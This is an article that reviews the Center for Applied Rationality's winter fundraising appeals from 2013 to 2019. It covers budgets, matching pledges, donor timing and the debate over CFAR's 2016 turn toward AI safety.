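# The Center for Applied Rationality's winter fundraisers, 2013–2019

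## What CFAR was and what donations paid for

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches reasoning skills, mostly in residential workshops of about four days. It asked the public for money every winter but one from 2013–14 through 2019–20. It published most of these appeals on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI). Many donors were regular readers of the forum, and a good number said in the comments how much they had given.

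CFAR grew out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI and was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, an undated chronology, traces the idea to 2011. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, kept finding that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk, and Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to do something about it. Trial camps followed in the summers of 2011 and 2012. The legal entity was set up in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation and took its present name a year later. CFAR's own account, quoted in EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, gives 2012 as the founding year and lists Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as the founders.

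In its December 2013 appeal, CFAR said it wanted to produce people who could solve important problems, "whatever the important problems turn out to be". It hoped to build a community with three properties. The first was competence, which meant getting things done, such as keeping to a plan, running a team or starting a company. The second was epistemic rationality, which meant forming accurate beliefs, especially where data are scarce or a person wants one answer to be true. The third was the wish to do good, which CFAR called "do-gooding". It wanted a community because someone with a demanding job can hardly work out alone which problems matter most, and because some projects need one person who knows the science and another who knows the policy world.

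About 350 people had taken part in CFAR's programmes by then. Much of CFAR's work towards its aim (research, alumni events, classes for gifted teenagers) brought in little or no money.

### The budget in 2013

A place at a workshop cost $3,900. CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2013, the annual public filing for American charities, describes a workshop as four days on site with roughly one instructor for every four participants, followed by six hour-long phone calls with an instructor. The pilot camps had not covered the cost of their own room and board. The seven workshops of 2013 did better as the year went on, and by December CFAR expected a full workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area to make a profit of about $25,000.

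That profit did not account for staff time or office rent. CFAR counted these among its fixed costs, which it put at about $40,000 a month: $30,000 for pay, $7,000 for the office and $3,000 for miscellaneous expenses. Five people each earned a full-time salary of $3,500 a month before tax, and most of the remaining pay went to hourly staff and contractors.

CFAR's fixed costs came to $480,000 a year. If each workshop made $25,000, CFAR would have needed about 19 a year to cover them, or one every two and a half to three weeks. It told donors that demand was not yet reliable enough for that pace. Interest from outside LessWrong was growing, but slowly. Even if seven workshops had each made $25,000, they would have brought in $175,000, leaving about $305,000 to come from other sources.

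The actual gap was wider, at about $430,000. CFAR reported spending $644,478 on its 2013 return, against programme income of $214,544. Contributions of $346,064 covered most of the gap, and about $54,000 of savings and a $30,000 loan covered the rest. CFAR's net assets fell over the year from $87,524 to $3,727.

Part of the strain came from CFAR's choice to run SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, a free programme for mathematically gifted high-school students. In 2013 it cost CFAR about $50,000 in direct costs, not counting staff time. The software companies Dropbox and Quixey gave $15,000 and $5,000 towards it. CFAR spent money it needed for payroll on a programme whose benefits were uncertain and far off, knowing that it would then run out of money at about the time of the winter appeal. It reasoned that people with great mathematical talent may shape future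 technology, possibly including AI, and that learning good thinking habits early might help them do it well.

By the time of the appeal, CFAR had essentially no savings, and the $30,000 loan was due in March 2014. CFAR said it could not continue its core operations if the fundraiser went poorly. Donations that winter therefore paid first for keeping CFAR running. Only money beyond that could fund the new plans in the appeal, such as cheaper and shorter courses, more work on epistemic rationality, and another controlled trial of the workshops.

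SPARC's costs rose in later years. CFAR put the total for 2015 at $90,942, of which $53,014 went to accommodation and classrooms (including a three-day session to prepare the instructors), $12,000 to CFAR salaries, about $12,000 to travel and nearly $11,000 to food. The total leaves out the work of the outside instructors, who were volunteers.

### The same sum for 2014

CFAR ran nine workshops in 2014. They brought in about $435,000 and cost about $210,000, not counting staff. That left $225,000, or $25,000 per workshop, as forecast in December 2013.

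Basic operating costs had gradually risen to about $42,000 a month, or $504,000 a year. Covering them would have taken 20 workshops. With nine, CFAR was about $279,000 short, only slightly less than the shortfall calculated for 2013, despite running two more workshops.

Very little else CFAR did that year made money either. Dropbox, Quixey and MIRI paid the $62,000 that SPARC cost, not counting staff time. A reunion for about 100 alumni took in $34,000 and cost $38,000. Four small experimental workshops for alumni earned about $14,000 in total and cost about $12,000. Income and sponsorship roughly covered the direct costs of these events, but not the salaries of the staff who designed and taught them. General donations paid the part of those salaries that income from the main workshops did not cover.

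CFAR never came close to running 20 workshops a year. Rice and Naik count four main workshops in 2015 and eight in 2017, and the eight include events for alumni and for MIRI's researchers.

### Who paid less than the full fee

CFAR gave some workshop participants financial aid so that they didn't have to pay the full $3,900. A major criterion was how inclined an applicant seemed to do good, and staff called the awards "altruism scholarships". Recipients included people from MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and two effective altruism organisations, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Giving What We Can. The effective altruism movement tries to find the ways of doing the most good per dollar or hour. Other recipients included students hoping to work out what to do with their careers, social entrepreneurs, someone in community policing, and staff of a large philanthropic foundation.

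CFAR named no separate fund for these awards. Each discounted place probably lowered a workshop's profit and left donors to cover more of CFAR's fixed costs. The discounts seem to have been large. In 2014, revenue averaged about $48,000 a workshop, or about 12 full fees at the 2013 price, while Rice and Naik estimate that the older workshops had about 25 participants. CFAR also tried cheaper, shorter workshops that autumn, which may explain some of the difference.

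Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, pledged that for five years from 2014 he would pay for workshop places for about 20 Estonian students a year who had won awards in mathematics and science. At the full fee this would come to $78,000 a year, though CFAR did not state the price per place. Because Estonia's population is small, CFAR thought it might be able to see whether training a sizeable share of a country's top students had effects beyond the students themselves.

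CFAR nevertheless told donors in 2013: "Your donations do not go to subsidize workshops!" In a narrow sense this was true. The average workshop paid for its venue, food and other direct costs and left money over, so a donor was not buying somebody else's holiday. (Tallinn's pledge did pay for attendance, but openly and for named places.)

Whether the statement holds in a wider sense depends on how much of the rent and the staff's time is counted as a workshop cost. Seven workshops at $25,000 each would cover about 36 percent of the year's fixed costs. If the workshops used more than that share, participants were paying less than their places cost and donors were making up the difference. The follow-up calls alone, for 25 people at each of seven workshops, come to more than 1,000 hours, or about half of one person's working year, before any teaching, recruiting or preparation. CFAR's staff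 also did research, ran SPARC and taught a free one-day course at an effective altruism conference, so the true share is hard to guess. It seems quite likely to have been above 36 percent, a possibility that CFAR's wording would have led few readers to consider.

### From paid workshops to free programmes

In 2013 CFAR ran free programmes on the side and worried about affording them. Over the next few years such programmes became a main use of its money. It ran a three-week summer programme for MIRI in 2015, and its *CFAR 2017 Retrospective* lists a multi-day workshop with a few MIRI researchers. In February 2018 the two organisations began a series called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. These programmes grew as CFAR turned towards AI safety, a change it announced in December 2016.

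Pete Michaud, then executive director, explained in *CFAR 2017 Fundraiser* (2017) that special programmes had mostly needed to be free to attract very able participants whether or not they could pay. A public workshop can fill its places with people who have $3,900 to spare, but a workshop for the few dozen people CFAR most wants to reach cannot also select for ability to pay.

Each paid workshop contributed about $25,000 towards CFAR's fixed costs, but free programmes cost it money, so it could run only as many as donors, grant-makers or partners would pay for. Salamon based her case for donating on this in a comment under *CFAR 2017 Retrospective* on LessWrong. She argued that the good CFAR did was almost linear in the number of free programmes, because those could go to the people who mattered most for AI. The number of free programmes, she said, was roughly linear in donations, at least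 within the range CFAR might plausibly raise, so doubling donations would roughly double the good.

The second step is easier to accept, since somebody has to pay for a programme that charges no fee. Michaud forecast that winter that raising 28 percent more money than the year before would yield 45 percent more impact than raising the same amount. Fixed costs could explain the difference. If about 38 percent of the earlier sum went on costs that don't depend on the number of programmes, then 28 percent more money would leave 45 percent more for programmes.

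The argument depends mostly on its first step, which has weaker support. That step holds only if the next free programme finds participants about as promising as the last one did, and teaching them makes about as much difference. When Salamon made the same case to effective altruists, she said that she knew of no good way to measure or establish it, and that many would probably disagree.

Donations in this period paid for staff attention as well as events. In *Metrics and Milestones*, a document about a possible grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy, CFAR said that without the money its executives would spend much of their time selling workshop seats. It expected that it would then reach only about 15 percent of its milestones, such as timely financial reports and clear measures of its own success.

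The tax filings show the change. The table uses the filings' figures as republished on ProPublica's page *Center For Applied Rationality*.

| Year | Programme income | Share of all revenue | Total expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $214,544 | 38.3% | $644,478 |
| 2014 | $84,147 | 8.9% | $817,941 |
| 2015 | $243,914 | 26.9% | $920,414 |
| 2016 | $252,193 | 12.7% | $1,311,803 |
| 2017 | $306,313 | 14.5% | $1,800,171 |
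| 2018 | $140,171 | 3.6% | $2,329,592 |
| 2019 | $162,738 | 10.4% | $2,171,434 |

The 2014 row does not match the $435,000 in workshop revenue that CFAR reported to its donors. CFAR may have recorded many of the fees as contributions that year, so the other rows also warrant some caution. Still, expenses more than tripled between 2013 and 2019, but programme income was lower at the end of that period than at the start.

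### Spending in 2018 and 2019

CFAR spent about $2.6 million in 2018, according to its informal overview of its finances for these two years. About 40 percent, a little over $1 million, went to buying and renovating a permanent venue. Another 25 percent or so, roughly $650,000, went to salaries, and the rest went to programmes and operating expenses. The venue replaced rented space, which had been costing CFAR about $500,000 a year according to *The Story CFAR*, a post supporting the 2017 appeal.

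The overview and the tax return for 2018 give different figures for total spending, as one would expect. A tax return counts a building mostly as an asset, whereas the overview treats the money as spent. The return also covers LessWrong, SPARC and a European summer programme, which were legally part of CFAR but had their own funding and managers. By this point, donations to CFAR's general appeal no longer paid for SPARC, although they had in 2013.

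CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2018 reports $792,979 in spending on the main workshops and $140,171 in income from them. It lists another $1.13 million in spending, and no income, for specialised programmes, research and training. The spending figures include salaries, so they are not comparable with the earlier figure of $25,000 profit per workshop. With salaries included, fees covered about 18 percent of the cost of the main workshops, so donors and foundations were by then paying for most of each place.

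CFAR spent about $1.4 million in the first ten months of 2019. By December it had taken in about $1.5 million, 84 percent from grants and 16 percent from workshops. Over the full year, the whole legal entity spent about $777,000 on salaries and executive pay, or 36 percent of its expenses, according to the filings that ProPublica republishes.

CFAR expected MIRI to reimburse it roughly $215,000 for some of the free programmes, namely the computer scientists' workshops and the summer fellows programme, so CFAR's own donors were not covering their whole cost. For 2020 it planned to spend about $115,000 a month, so its 2019 workshop revenue of about $240,000 would have covered about two months.

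## Targets, matching pledges and sums raised each winter

CFAR's winter appeals relied on matching pledges in the early years. Larger donors promised to give a dollar for each dollar that others gave by a deadline, up to a limit, so CFAR could tell readers that their gifts would count double. Whether gifts did count double depends on what the larger donors would otherwise have done with their money.

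### The match of 2013–14

In the winter of 2013–14, CFAR had nine matching pledges totalling $150,000, open until 31 January 2014. They came from Matt Wage, Peter McCluskey, Benjamin Hoffman, Liron Shapira, Satvik Beri, Kevin Harrington, Jonathan Weissman, Ted Suzman and, jointly, Janos Kramar and Victoria Krakovna. If other donors gave the full $150,000, CFAR would receive $300,000, enough to cover seven and a half months of its fixed costs.

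CFAR (2013) described the drive as "almost twice the size of last year's". The previous drive, at the start of 2013, had raised $166,000. That sum probably includes matching money, since half of it is $83,000 and $150,000 is a little under twice that.

Wage pledged the last $50,000 and promised not to give it to CFAR unless donors filled the match. CFAR pointed this out to readers who might suspect that the backers would give the money anyway. It did not say the same about the other $100,000.

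CFAR's wording is unclear about exactly how Wage's condition worked. Wage may have meant to add a dollar for each dollar above $100,000, or to give either the whole $50,000 or nothing. The table shows how much a $1,000 gift would have added to CFAR's income under each reading, assuming the other backers would have given their $100,000 anyway.

| Total from all other donors | Wage adds dollar for dollar | Wage gives $50,000 or nothing |
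|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $120,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| $149,500 | $1,500 | $51,000 |
| $160,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If Wage too would have given anyway, a $1,000 gift was worth $1,000 in every row. Donors could not know which row they would end up in. On the all-or-nothing reading, a $1,000 gift was worth $1,000 plus $50,000 times the chance that it would fill the match. A 2 percent chance would have doubled the gift's value.

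Wage promised only to withhold the $50,000 from CFAR, and might well have given it to another charity. A donor who cared about more than CFAR's finances, and thought the other charity 80 percent as good, should have valued moving each $1,000 of Wage's money to CFAR at $200. CFAR did say that its claim about doubling held "given some simplifications".

CFAR was generous in what it counted towards the match. When one reader pledged $50 a month, Salamon agreed to count the full year's $600 immediately, so the match could fill before all the money had arrived. CFAR also counted employers' contributions. One of the match's backers gave $750 on top of their matching pledge and expected their employer to add another $750, for a total of $3,000 after matching.

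Readers announced gifts of €40 and up in the comments. CFAR also offered prizes, and one reader who had meant to give $1,000 gave $1,500 after seeing that the larger amount earned an art print. The largest gift announced was by far $40,000, more than a quarter of what donors needed to raise. A commenter later reported that the drive had succeeded.

### The appeals side by side

| Winter | Target | Match | Deadline | Result |
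|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Not established | Probably about $83,000 | Not established | $166,000 |
| 2013–14 | Fill the match | $150,000 | 31 January 2014 | Reportedly filled; exact sum not established |
| 2014–15 | Fill the match | $120,000 | 31 January 2015 | $100,800 with under four hours left; final sum not established |
| 2015–16 | Not established | Yes; size not established | Not established | Not established; poor, according to Open Philanthropy |
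| 2016–17 | $250,000 as a first target (year probable) | Not established | Not established | About $400,000, inferred from the next appeal |
| 2017–18 | $740,000 | None mentioned in the appeal | Not established | $759,829 by 10 January; $768,000 in the end |
| 2018–19 | No appeal | – | – | – |
| 2019–20 | $200,000, with a stretch goal of $650,000 | Not established | 15 January 2020 | $225,552 |
| 2025–26 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

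The results are not directly comparable, because the $100,800 from January 2015 excludes the backers' money, while the $166,000 from 2012–13 probably includes it.

### The shortfall of January 2015

Four days before the 2014–15 deadline, CFAR had raised about a third of the $120,000 it needed to fill the match. It posted a reminder on LessWrong and promised to write at least two posts on techniques it had never shared there if donors filled the match. With three hours and 39 minutes left, the total was $100,800. Roughly $60,000 had been added over those four days, though some of it may have been pledged but not yet paid, because CFAR was again counting a year of monthly payments upfront.

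It is unclear whether donors gave the last $19,200. CFAR's operating costs averaged $40,000 a month in 2015, and it wrote that a bit over half of the money covering them came from donations, which suggests about $250,000 in donations for the year. That is consistent with a filled match, which would have brought in $240,000, but doesn't prove it, since some of the appeal's money arrived in December 2014 and some of the 2015 donations were presumably unrelated to the appeal.

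While the total was still low, a reader compared it with the previous winter's and took the drop as a sign that people now thought CFAR less effective. Salamon replied that donations are uneven, that much of the previous year's support had come from a few large gifts, and that a lot of money tends to arrive at the end. She also suspected that some donors had given extra help once, when CFAR was younger and more fragile. She thought the reader would learn more by talking to her or to workshop alumni than by reasoning from the running total.

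The $40,000 gift of the year before supports her first point, and the last four days of the drive confirmed her prediction about late money. Her answer doesn't explain why MIRI, which drew on many of the same readers, had no such trouble. MIRI's *2014 Winter Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014) reported that more than 75 donors had filled its match over three weeks early, for a total above $200,000 including the matching money. If about half of that came from the donors themselves, they gave MIRI roughly what CFAR's donors had given by the final evening, and the two charities differed much more in the timing of donations than in the amount.

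The reader who had asked the question eventually donated. So did an undergraduate who had planned to give $180, their charity budget for the whole year, to a malaria charity. The undergraduate reasoned that a gift was worth far more if it kept CFAR in existence than if CFAR already had enough money, which would make a low fundraising total a reason to give.

### Why donors waited

*Waiting to Donate*, a LessWrong post by someone who had attended several CFAR workshops, described CFAR appeals as normally raising almost nothing in the first 80 percent of the time and most of the money in the last week or so. By 15 December, 30 percent of the way through that year's appeal, eight people had given $2,523 towards a first target of $250,000.

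The post most likely dates from 2016. It links to an article from November 2015, so it cannot be earlier than that, and CFAR published its 2017 appeal on 16 December, a day too late for the post to be from that year. December 2015 is unlikely because CFAR was running a matching drive then, and a post about when to give would probably have mentioned it.

The writer saw two reasons for donors to wait. A donor may fear that the fundraiser will fail, in which case $1,000 might achieve little and wouldn't be returned. A donor may also want to see whether CFAR still needs the money near the end, and give elsewhere if it doesn't. Either reason makes sense for one person, but if everybody waits, nobody learns anything by waiting. The writer proposed that CFAR set a minimum total and refund everyone if the fundraiser fell short, as the crowdfunding site Kickstarter does. CFAR could also publish donors'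 names in the order they gave.

A refund would reassure donors who feared the fundraiser would fail. It would do little to stop donors from waiting to see what others gave, and a conditional match may encourage them to wait. If Wage's pledge was all-or-nothing, a gift mattered most when the total was just short of $150,000, so a calculating donor would have watched the total and given late. But in 2013–14 CFAR had no programmer on staff and updated its progress bar by hand about once a day, which made the total harder to follow. A donor who had given $1,000 complained that when the bar didn't move, nobody could tell whether giving had stopped or CFAR just hadn't updated it.

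Because donations came late, CFAR began each year without knowing what it could afford. In December 2013 it told applicants for curriculum designer positions that it would look at their applications after the drive, if the drive met its target. In December 2017 CFAR (2017) could promise its alumni a January workshop and a few other events, but said that its plans for the rest of 2018 depended heavily on the fundraiser and on whether it could buy a venue.

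### The appeals of 2015–16 and 2016–17

CFAR began its 2015–16 fundraiser "farther behind" than a year earlier. It expected to end 2015 with about $30,000 less than it started with, even counting the previous winter's donations. Over the preceding eight months, it had wanted to hire at least three people who were keen to join, but it could not afford their salaries. It said most of its funding came from small donors.

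CFAR also told donors that one more push might make it largely or even entirely self-supporting in 2016. This depended on a plan to recruit about 1,000 new workshop participants that year, which required hiring a very good salesperson. According to Michaud, 167 people came in 2016. The forecast badly misled donors who gave that winter hoping CFAR would soon stop needing them, although CFAR had named the sales hire as the main weak point of its plan.

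Open Philanthropy's account of a 2016 grant, *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, says that the appeal "went relatively poorly" and left CFAR with very small reserves. CFAR had net assets of $121,177 at the end of 2015, according to Siviq, a website that compiles tax filings. That would cover less than three months of operating costs at the $44,000 a month CFAR was then spending.

The 2016–17 appeal overlapped with CFAR's announcement that it would focus on AI safety. It apparently raised about $400,000, judging by figures from a year later, well above its first target of $250,000. CFAR wanted $740,000 from individuals in 2017–18, and Michaud wrote that raising only as much as the winter before would leave it about $340,000 short. If the 2016–17 appeal is also the one in *Waiting to Donate*, more than 99 percent of the money came after 15 December.

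### The 2017–18 appeal and the venue

The $740,000 target was part of a budget of about $1.2 million for 2018. Michaud planned to spend $640,000 on payroll, $380,000 on programmes and $130,000 on the office and supplies, and hoped for a $400,000 grant and $60,000 in workshop profits. If CFAR raised the full sum, it would run two main workshops and about 24 special programmes. If donors gave only as much as they had the year before, it would run nine main workshops to earn money and about 11 special programmes.

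Judging by these figures, Michaud probably made a slip in telling donors that 28 percent more money would bring 45 percent more impact. The $340,000 shortfall was 28 percent of the full budget, and Michaud estimated that it would reduce impact by 45 percent, so both percentages describe a fall from the larger plan to the smaller one. Compared with the smaller plan, the larger one would have given CFAR 40 percent more money and, if the forecast was right, about 82 percent more impact. Fixed costs would have to make up about half of the smaller budget, not 38 percent, to account for that difference.

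The full plan assumed that CFAR would have its own venue. It had searched for more than a year, but place after place had inadequate septic systems, hostile neighbours or other hidden defects. By December 2017 it had agreed terms for the Bay Hill Mansion in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. CFAR's *Bodega Bay Venue Rental Information* describes a former bed and breakfast with 12 bedrooms, 50 beds and a classroom for 40 people.

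CFAR (2017) estimated that buying a building would save it about $380,000 a year, more than individuals had given it in all of 2017. It was paying almost $500,000 a year in rent for about 10 workshop days a month. It expected a mortgage and upkeep to cost at most $10,000 a month, and it could use the building every day. Counting staff time and the extra workshops it could run, CFAR raised its estimate to nearly $600,000 a year.

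The larger estimate is less convincing. CFAR increased the saving by a third because it would run a third more workshops, but without its own building it would not have held those extra workshops, so it would have had no rent to pay for them. Both estimates also leave out the $800,000 down payment, which would take more than two years to recover even at $380,000 a year.

Some donors believed their gifts would determine whether CFAR could buy a permanent home. The blogger who wrote *The Story CFAR* gave $4,000 and told readers that the purchase would be possible if the appeal went well. The person leading CFAR's venue search corrected this in the comments. The purchase depended mostly on a grant of about $800,000 for the down payment, and without it CFAR might have to lease a building even if the appeal reached its target. The appeal would mainly determine how many special programmes CFAR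 could run in place of ordinary workshops.

Individuals gave $768,000 to the appeal, which *Fundraising and Leadership Updates* called the most successful in CFAR's history. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on threats to humanity's survival, gave $800,000 for the down payment on the venue. CFAR announced the purchase in February 2018 but could not expect to use the building until June or July, so it could save at most about half the forecast amount that year. In August, after some months of renovation, CFAR reported that the venue was running.

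### The winter without an appeal

CFAR did not ask the public for money in the winter of 2018–19. Alumni had taken allegations of sexual harassment and manipulation by a community member to a volunteer council they used to settle disputes. The council handled the case badly, and CFAR disbanded it in September 2018. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who had succeeded Michaud as executive director, accepted that CFAR was at fault insofar as it had given the volunteers too little support and oversight.

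According to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the decision not to hold an appeal was linked to this case and left CFAR short of money in 2019. Grants kept it from making major cuts. CFAR listed no income from individual donors for the first eleven months of 2019, whereas its 2017–18 appeal had raised more than $750,000 from them.

### The last appeal before the pause, and the return

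CFAR opened its next appeal on 18 December 2019. It estimated that it had enough funding for about 12 months, but only $650,000 of that was cash, which would cover less than six months' spending. The rest was mostly grants and repayments it expected to receive. CFAR preferred to have 18 months' funding, and the extra six months would have cost about $690,000. This may explain why it set a stretch goal of $650,000 as well as a basic target of $200,000.

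Telleen-Lawton (2019) told LessWrong readers in *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser* that donations were "unusually valuable" because CFAR's long-term funding was uncertain and it could not make long-term plans. The post received one comment, from someone who had just donated, while the 2013 appeal had received 117. Readers were still interested in CFAR, since a question-and-answer session it held on the forum during the 2019 appeal received 329 comments. Donors gave $225,552, enough for about two months of spending, whereas two winters earlier they had given enough for nearly eight months of the planned budget.

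In June 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic, CFAR announced a sabbatical. Its staff would read and study while they decided what to do next. CFAR began appealing to the public for money again around the turn of 2025–26, after it had resumed workshops. It said it needed to pay for staff time, food, lodging and flights to sustain a community that would practise and develop its methods. It also invited readers to help by renting the Bodega Bay venue.

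## The December 2016 announcement on AI safety and the response

On 3 December 2016, around the start of that winter's fundraiser, Anna Salamon announced on LessWrong that CFAR would focus on people working on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Her main concern was AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing such a disaster. Until then, many participants and donors had understood CFAR to be "cause-neutral", meaning that it taught people to think and let them choose which problems to work on.

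CFAR had done some AI work before the announcement. Its 2013 aim of helping with whatever problems proved important allowed for any cause, but in July 2015 it ran the three-week MIRI Summer Fellows programme. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* describes the programme as relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI. It also lists a recommended grant of $111,757 that year for a workshop for 45 promising AI students, which was possibly the same event. By the end of 2016 CFAR had also held a workshop for machine-learning researchers and another on AI safety strategy.

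### What Salamon announced

In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) said that CFAR wanted a simple, clear mission, like the one that had brought order to the old Singularity Institute. She started from the view, set out in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that general AI will matter enormously if anyone invents it. She had looked for a highly competent group that already had the problem under control and had found none.

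She thought that weaknesses in "our collective epistemology", meaning how people form beliefs together, held AI safety back more than a shortage of supporters did. Making AI safe is a research problem, and in her view nobody yet held opinions that would solve it if they spread. If she was right, persuading another thousand people to repeat the current opinions would achieve little, while helping a few researchers reason better might lead to an answer.

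CFAR would now focus on three groups. The first was students, researchers and project managers in AI and machine learning who cared about AI safety. The second was students and others in the effective altruism movement who were choosing careers. The third was "rationality geeks", who wanted to find out how good thinking works and make it work on confusing subjects such as AI safety. Salamon suspected that training these people was how CFAR could most improve humanity's chance of survival per dollar, though she added that this partly reflected CFAR's own abilities.

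She called the approach "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", meaning that CFAR would try to make people more accurate rather than press its own opinions about AI on them. A Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

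The slogan drew criticism from mathematically minded readers. The commenter JonahSinick pointed out that a lower Brier score is better, so boosting it would mean making people worse forecasters. The score also barely distinguishes someone who gave an event a 1 percent chance from someone who gave it a one-in-a-million chance, even after the event happens. Salamon told another reader that the name was just a pun. She had meant that improving people's accuracy was better than promoting almost any particular view.

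A week later came a longer text, which Salamon (2016), in *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)*, linked for LessWrong readers. It promised "high-quality training to a small number of people" whom CFAR thought unusually well placed to help the world. It observed that in physics, or in running a laundromat, people can defer to established authorities because experience has tested the methods. CFAR presumably saw no such authorities on existential risk, which would make individual judgement more important there. The statement also argued that uncertainty was no reason to proceed at half speed. A commenter called sen objected that a driver has to pick one road, whereas CFAR could run several kinds of programme at once. (Sen later withdrew the comment.)

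On 12 December, Salamon's *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* set out which parts of cause neutrality CFAR would keep. Staff would share all the information students would want, including facts that staff thought misleading or likely to lead to the "wrong" conclusion. They would introduce students to skilled thinkers, whatever those thinkers believed. They would avoid any teaching method that would work less well if students knew how it worked. But CFAR would not serve every use of rationality equally, because it was too small to divide its effort that widely.

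### How readers understood it

Many readers took the announcement to be more sweeping than it was. The title of the first post was easy to misread as "CFAR's new focus: AI Safety", and at least one person did so until another commenter pointed out the difference. Some assumed general workshops would end, but Salamon replied that they would continue "at least for now", with less direct focus but probably about as much development time. CFAR valued an independent community of people interested in rationality, and it still needed the workshop fees.

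Salamon's wording caused some of the confusion. In a note added after an open house on the day of the first post, she wrote that CFAR's aim was "explicitly AI Safety", while promising to keep investing in the general art of rationality. A reader posting as owencb said this framing mattered a great deal, even if the planned activities stayed the same. Salamon then deleted the note.

Others saw CFAR as a supplier of talent. One reader summed up its earlier role as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk" and worried that fewer people would now move to the Bay Area. Another did not mind, provided those who came were more relevant to AI safety. Neither Salamon's posts nor the quoted parts of the mission statement set a recruitment goal, and her argument about collective reasoning was a reason not to value the number of recruits for its own sake. But the summer fellows programme had already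 found staff for MIRI, and CFAR was now choosing participants partly by how much they might affect AI, so supplying talent was a likely result of the announcement.

By mid-December the question had reached Arbital, a website for debating claims. Zolayvar (2016) claimed in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* that CFAR had revised its mission "to partly be focused on AI safety". That seems a fair summary, but Salamon asked for a button to mark it as the wrong question. She described CFAR's purpose as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but admitted she hadn't worked out how to put it clearly.

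The discussion was confused by two meanings of "cause-neutral". Effective altruists often use the term to mean choosing a cause impartially, by how much good the work would do, so an organisation can settle on AI safety and remain cause-neutral. Most of CFAR's critics meant that it should go on serving people with many different causes.

### Would an official cause distort the teaching?

The most developed objection came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of CFAR's first camps in 2011. In a comment on *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, the lawyer argued that neutrality protected the methods of rationality while they were still new. If CFAR's staff worked almost entirely with people concerned about AI, and mostly socialised with them, they would be tempted to develop and teach only the ways of reasoning that made AI risk look most important. Even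 honest staff would miss techniques that people with other interests might have invented.

Progress on AI risk is also hard to observe. By contrast, anyone can look up the global average temperature, and a campaigner against nuclear weapons who has not secured a single warhead in ten years knows something is wrong. The lawyer asked how an outsider could tell whether CFAR was failing to reduce AI risk. The experts best able to judge might be people CFAR had trained, who may have come to see it as a source of wisdom.

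The lawyer objected to replacing general seminars with more seminars for AI researchers, but not to running both. An example of such a change would be going from two of each per quarter to four for AI researchers. The lawyer estimated that the loss of outside ideas would outweigh the benefit of the extra seminars and leave AI risk higher than before.

Salamon's promises about openness answered only part of this. A student who hears every side of the argument about AI is less likely to leave with a borrowed opinion. But the lawyer was mainly worried about which techniques CFAR would discover, and treating students fairly does little about that. Salamon came closer to an answer in her deleted note, where she promised "explore" workshops, some without a deliberate connection to AI safety, on the grounds that play helps generate new techniques. The workshops depended on funding.

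Another commenter questioned whether AI researchers needed CFAR, arguing that people who know a lot about AI have already succeeded at something difficult, which suggests that they can use their intelligence well. A defender of CFAR replied that clever people often don't examine their own thinking, and that an AI researcher might dismiss safety concerns because accepting them would mean admitting that their work was dangerous. The sceptic answered that an AI safety researcher likewise has a motive to exaggerate the danger, since otherwise they are "a nobody working on a non-problem".

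Both sides then cited a story told by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped identify the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long projects take. Kahneman once asked a team writing a textbook on judgement how long the book would take, and most estimates were around two years. One member then recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on and took eight years. One commenter thought this showed that experts don't automatically apply what they know to their own lives. The sceptic concluded that teaching rationality doesn't work, since even Kahneman had fallen for the fallacy. A third commenter noted that this conclusion is too strong, because knowing about a bias might reduce it without removing it. The story gives some support to the view that experts have room to improve, but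 it isn't evidence that a four-day workshop improves them.

### Pressure, a second organisation and AI's image

owencb worried about what would happen to participants' opinions. An organisation with AI safety as its stated aim would put more pressure on people to accept the community's view of AI, when Salamon's own argument required them to think it through. Her promises of 12 December met much of this concern. owencb welcomed them, became more supportive of CFAR's having an official view, and asked it to put the promises into even its shortest mission statements. Salamon had also explained in the first post that "we believe" referred to how CFAR would act as an organisation, and that individual staff were free to disagree.

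owencb's preferred remedy was a second organisation. The charity evaluator GiveWell had not changed its direction to make room for the broader grant-making of Open Philanthropy, which had split off from it. CFAR could likewise remain a general rationality organisation while a new group worked on reasoning about AI. Replying under *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon guessed that there was too little money and staff for a good standalone rationality organisation. owencb guessed the opposite, and expected that even if the resources were marginal in 2016, they would be ample within a few years. If the two did separate, the general organisation should keep CFAR's name, which would be worth more to it.

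owencb's forecast about money looks reasonable. CFAR's annual expenses rose by about $1 million between 2016 and 2018, more than it had spent in all of 2015. That increase somewhat overstates the support for the forecast, because CFAR's accounts also covered LessWrong and other projects with their own funding, and some donors presumably gave because of the AI work. It is much harder to say whether enough good teachers were available.

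A participant who had greatly enjoyed the May workshop said they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate", despite sharing staff and an office. They were sceptical of MIRI's work and uncomfortable being linked to AI safety in front of other people. The response they most feared was "oh, the basilisk people?", a reference to a notorious LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who did not help create it.

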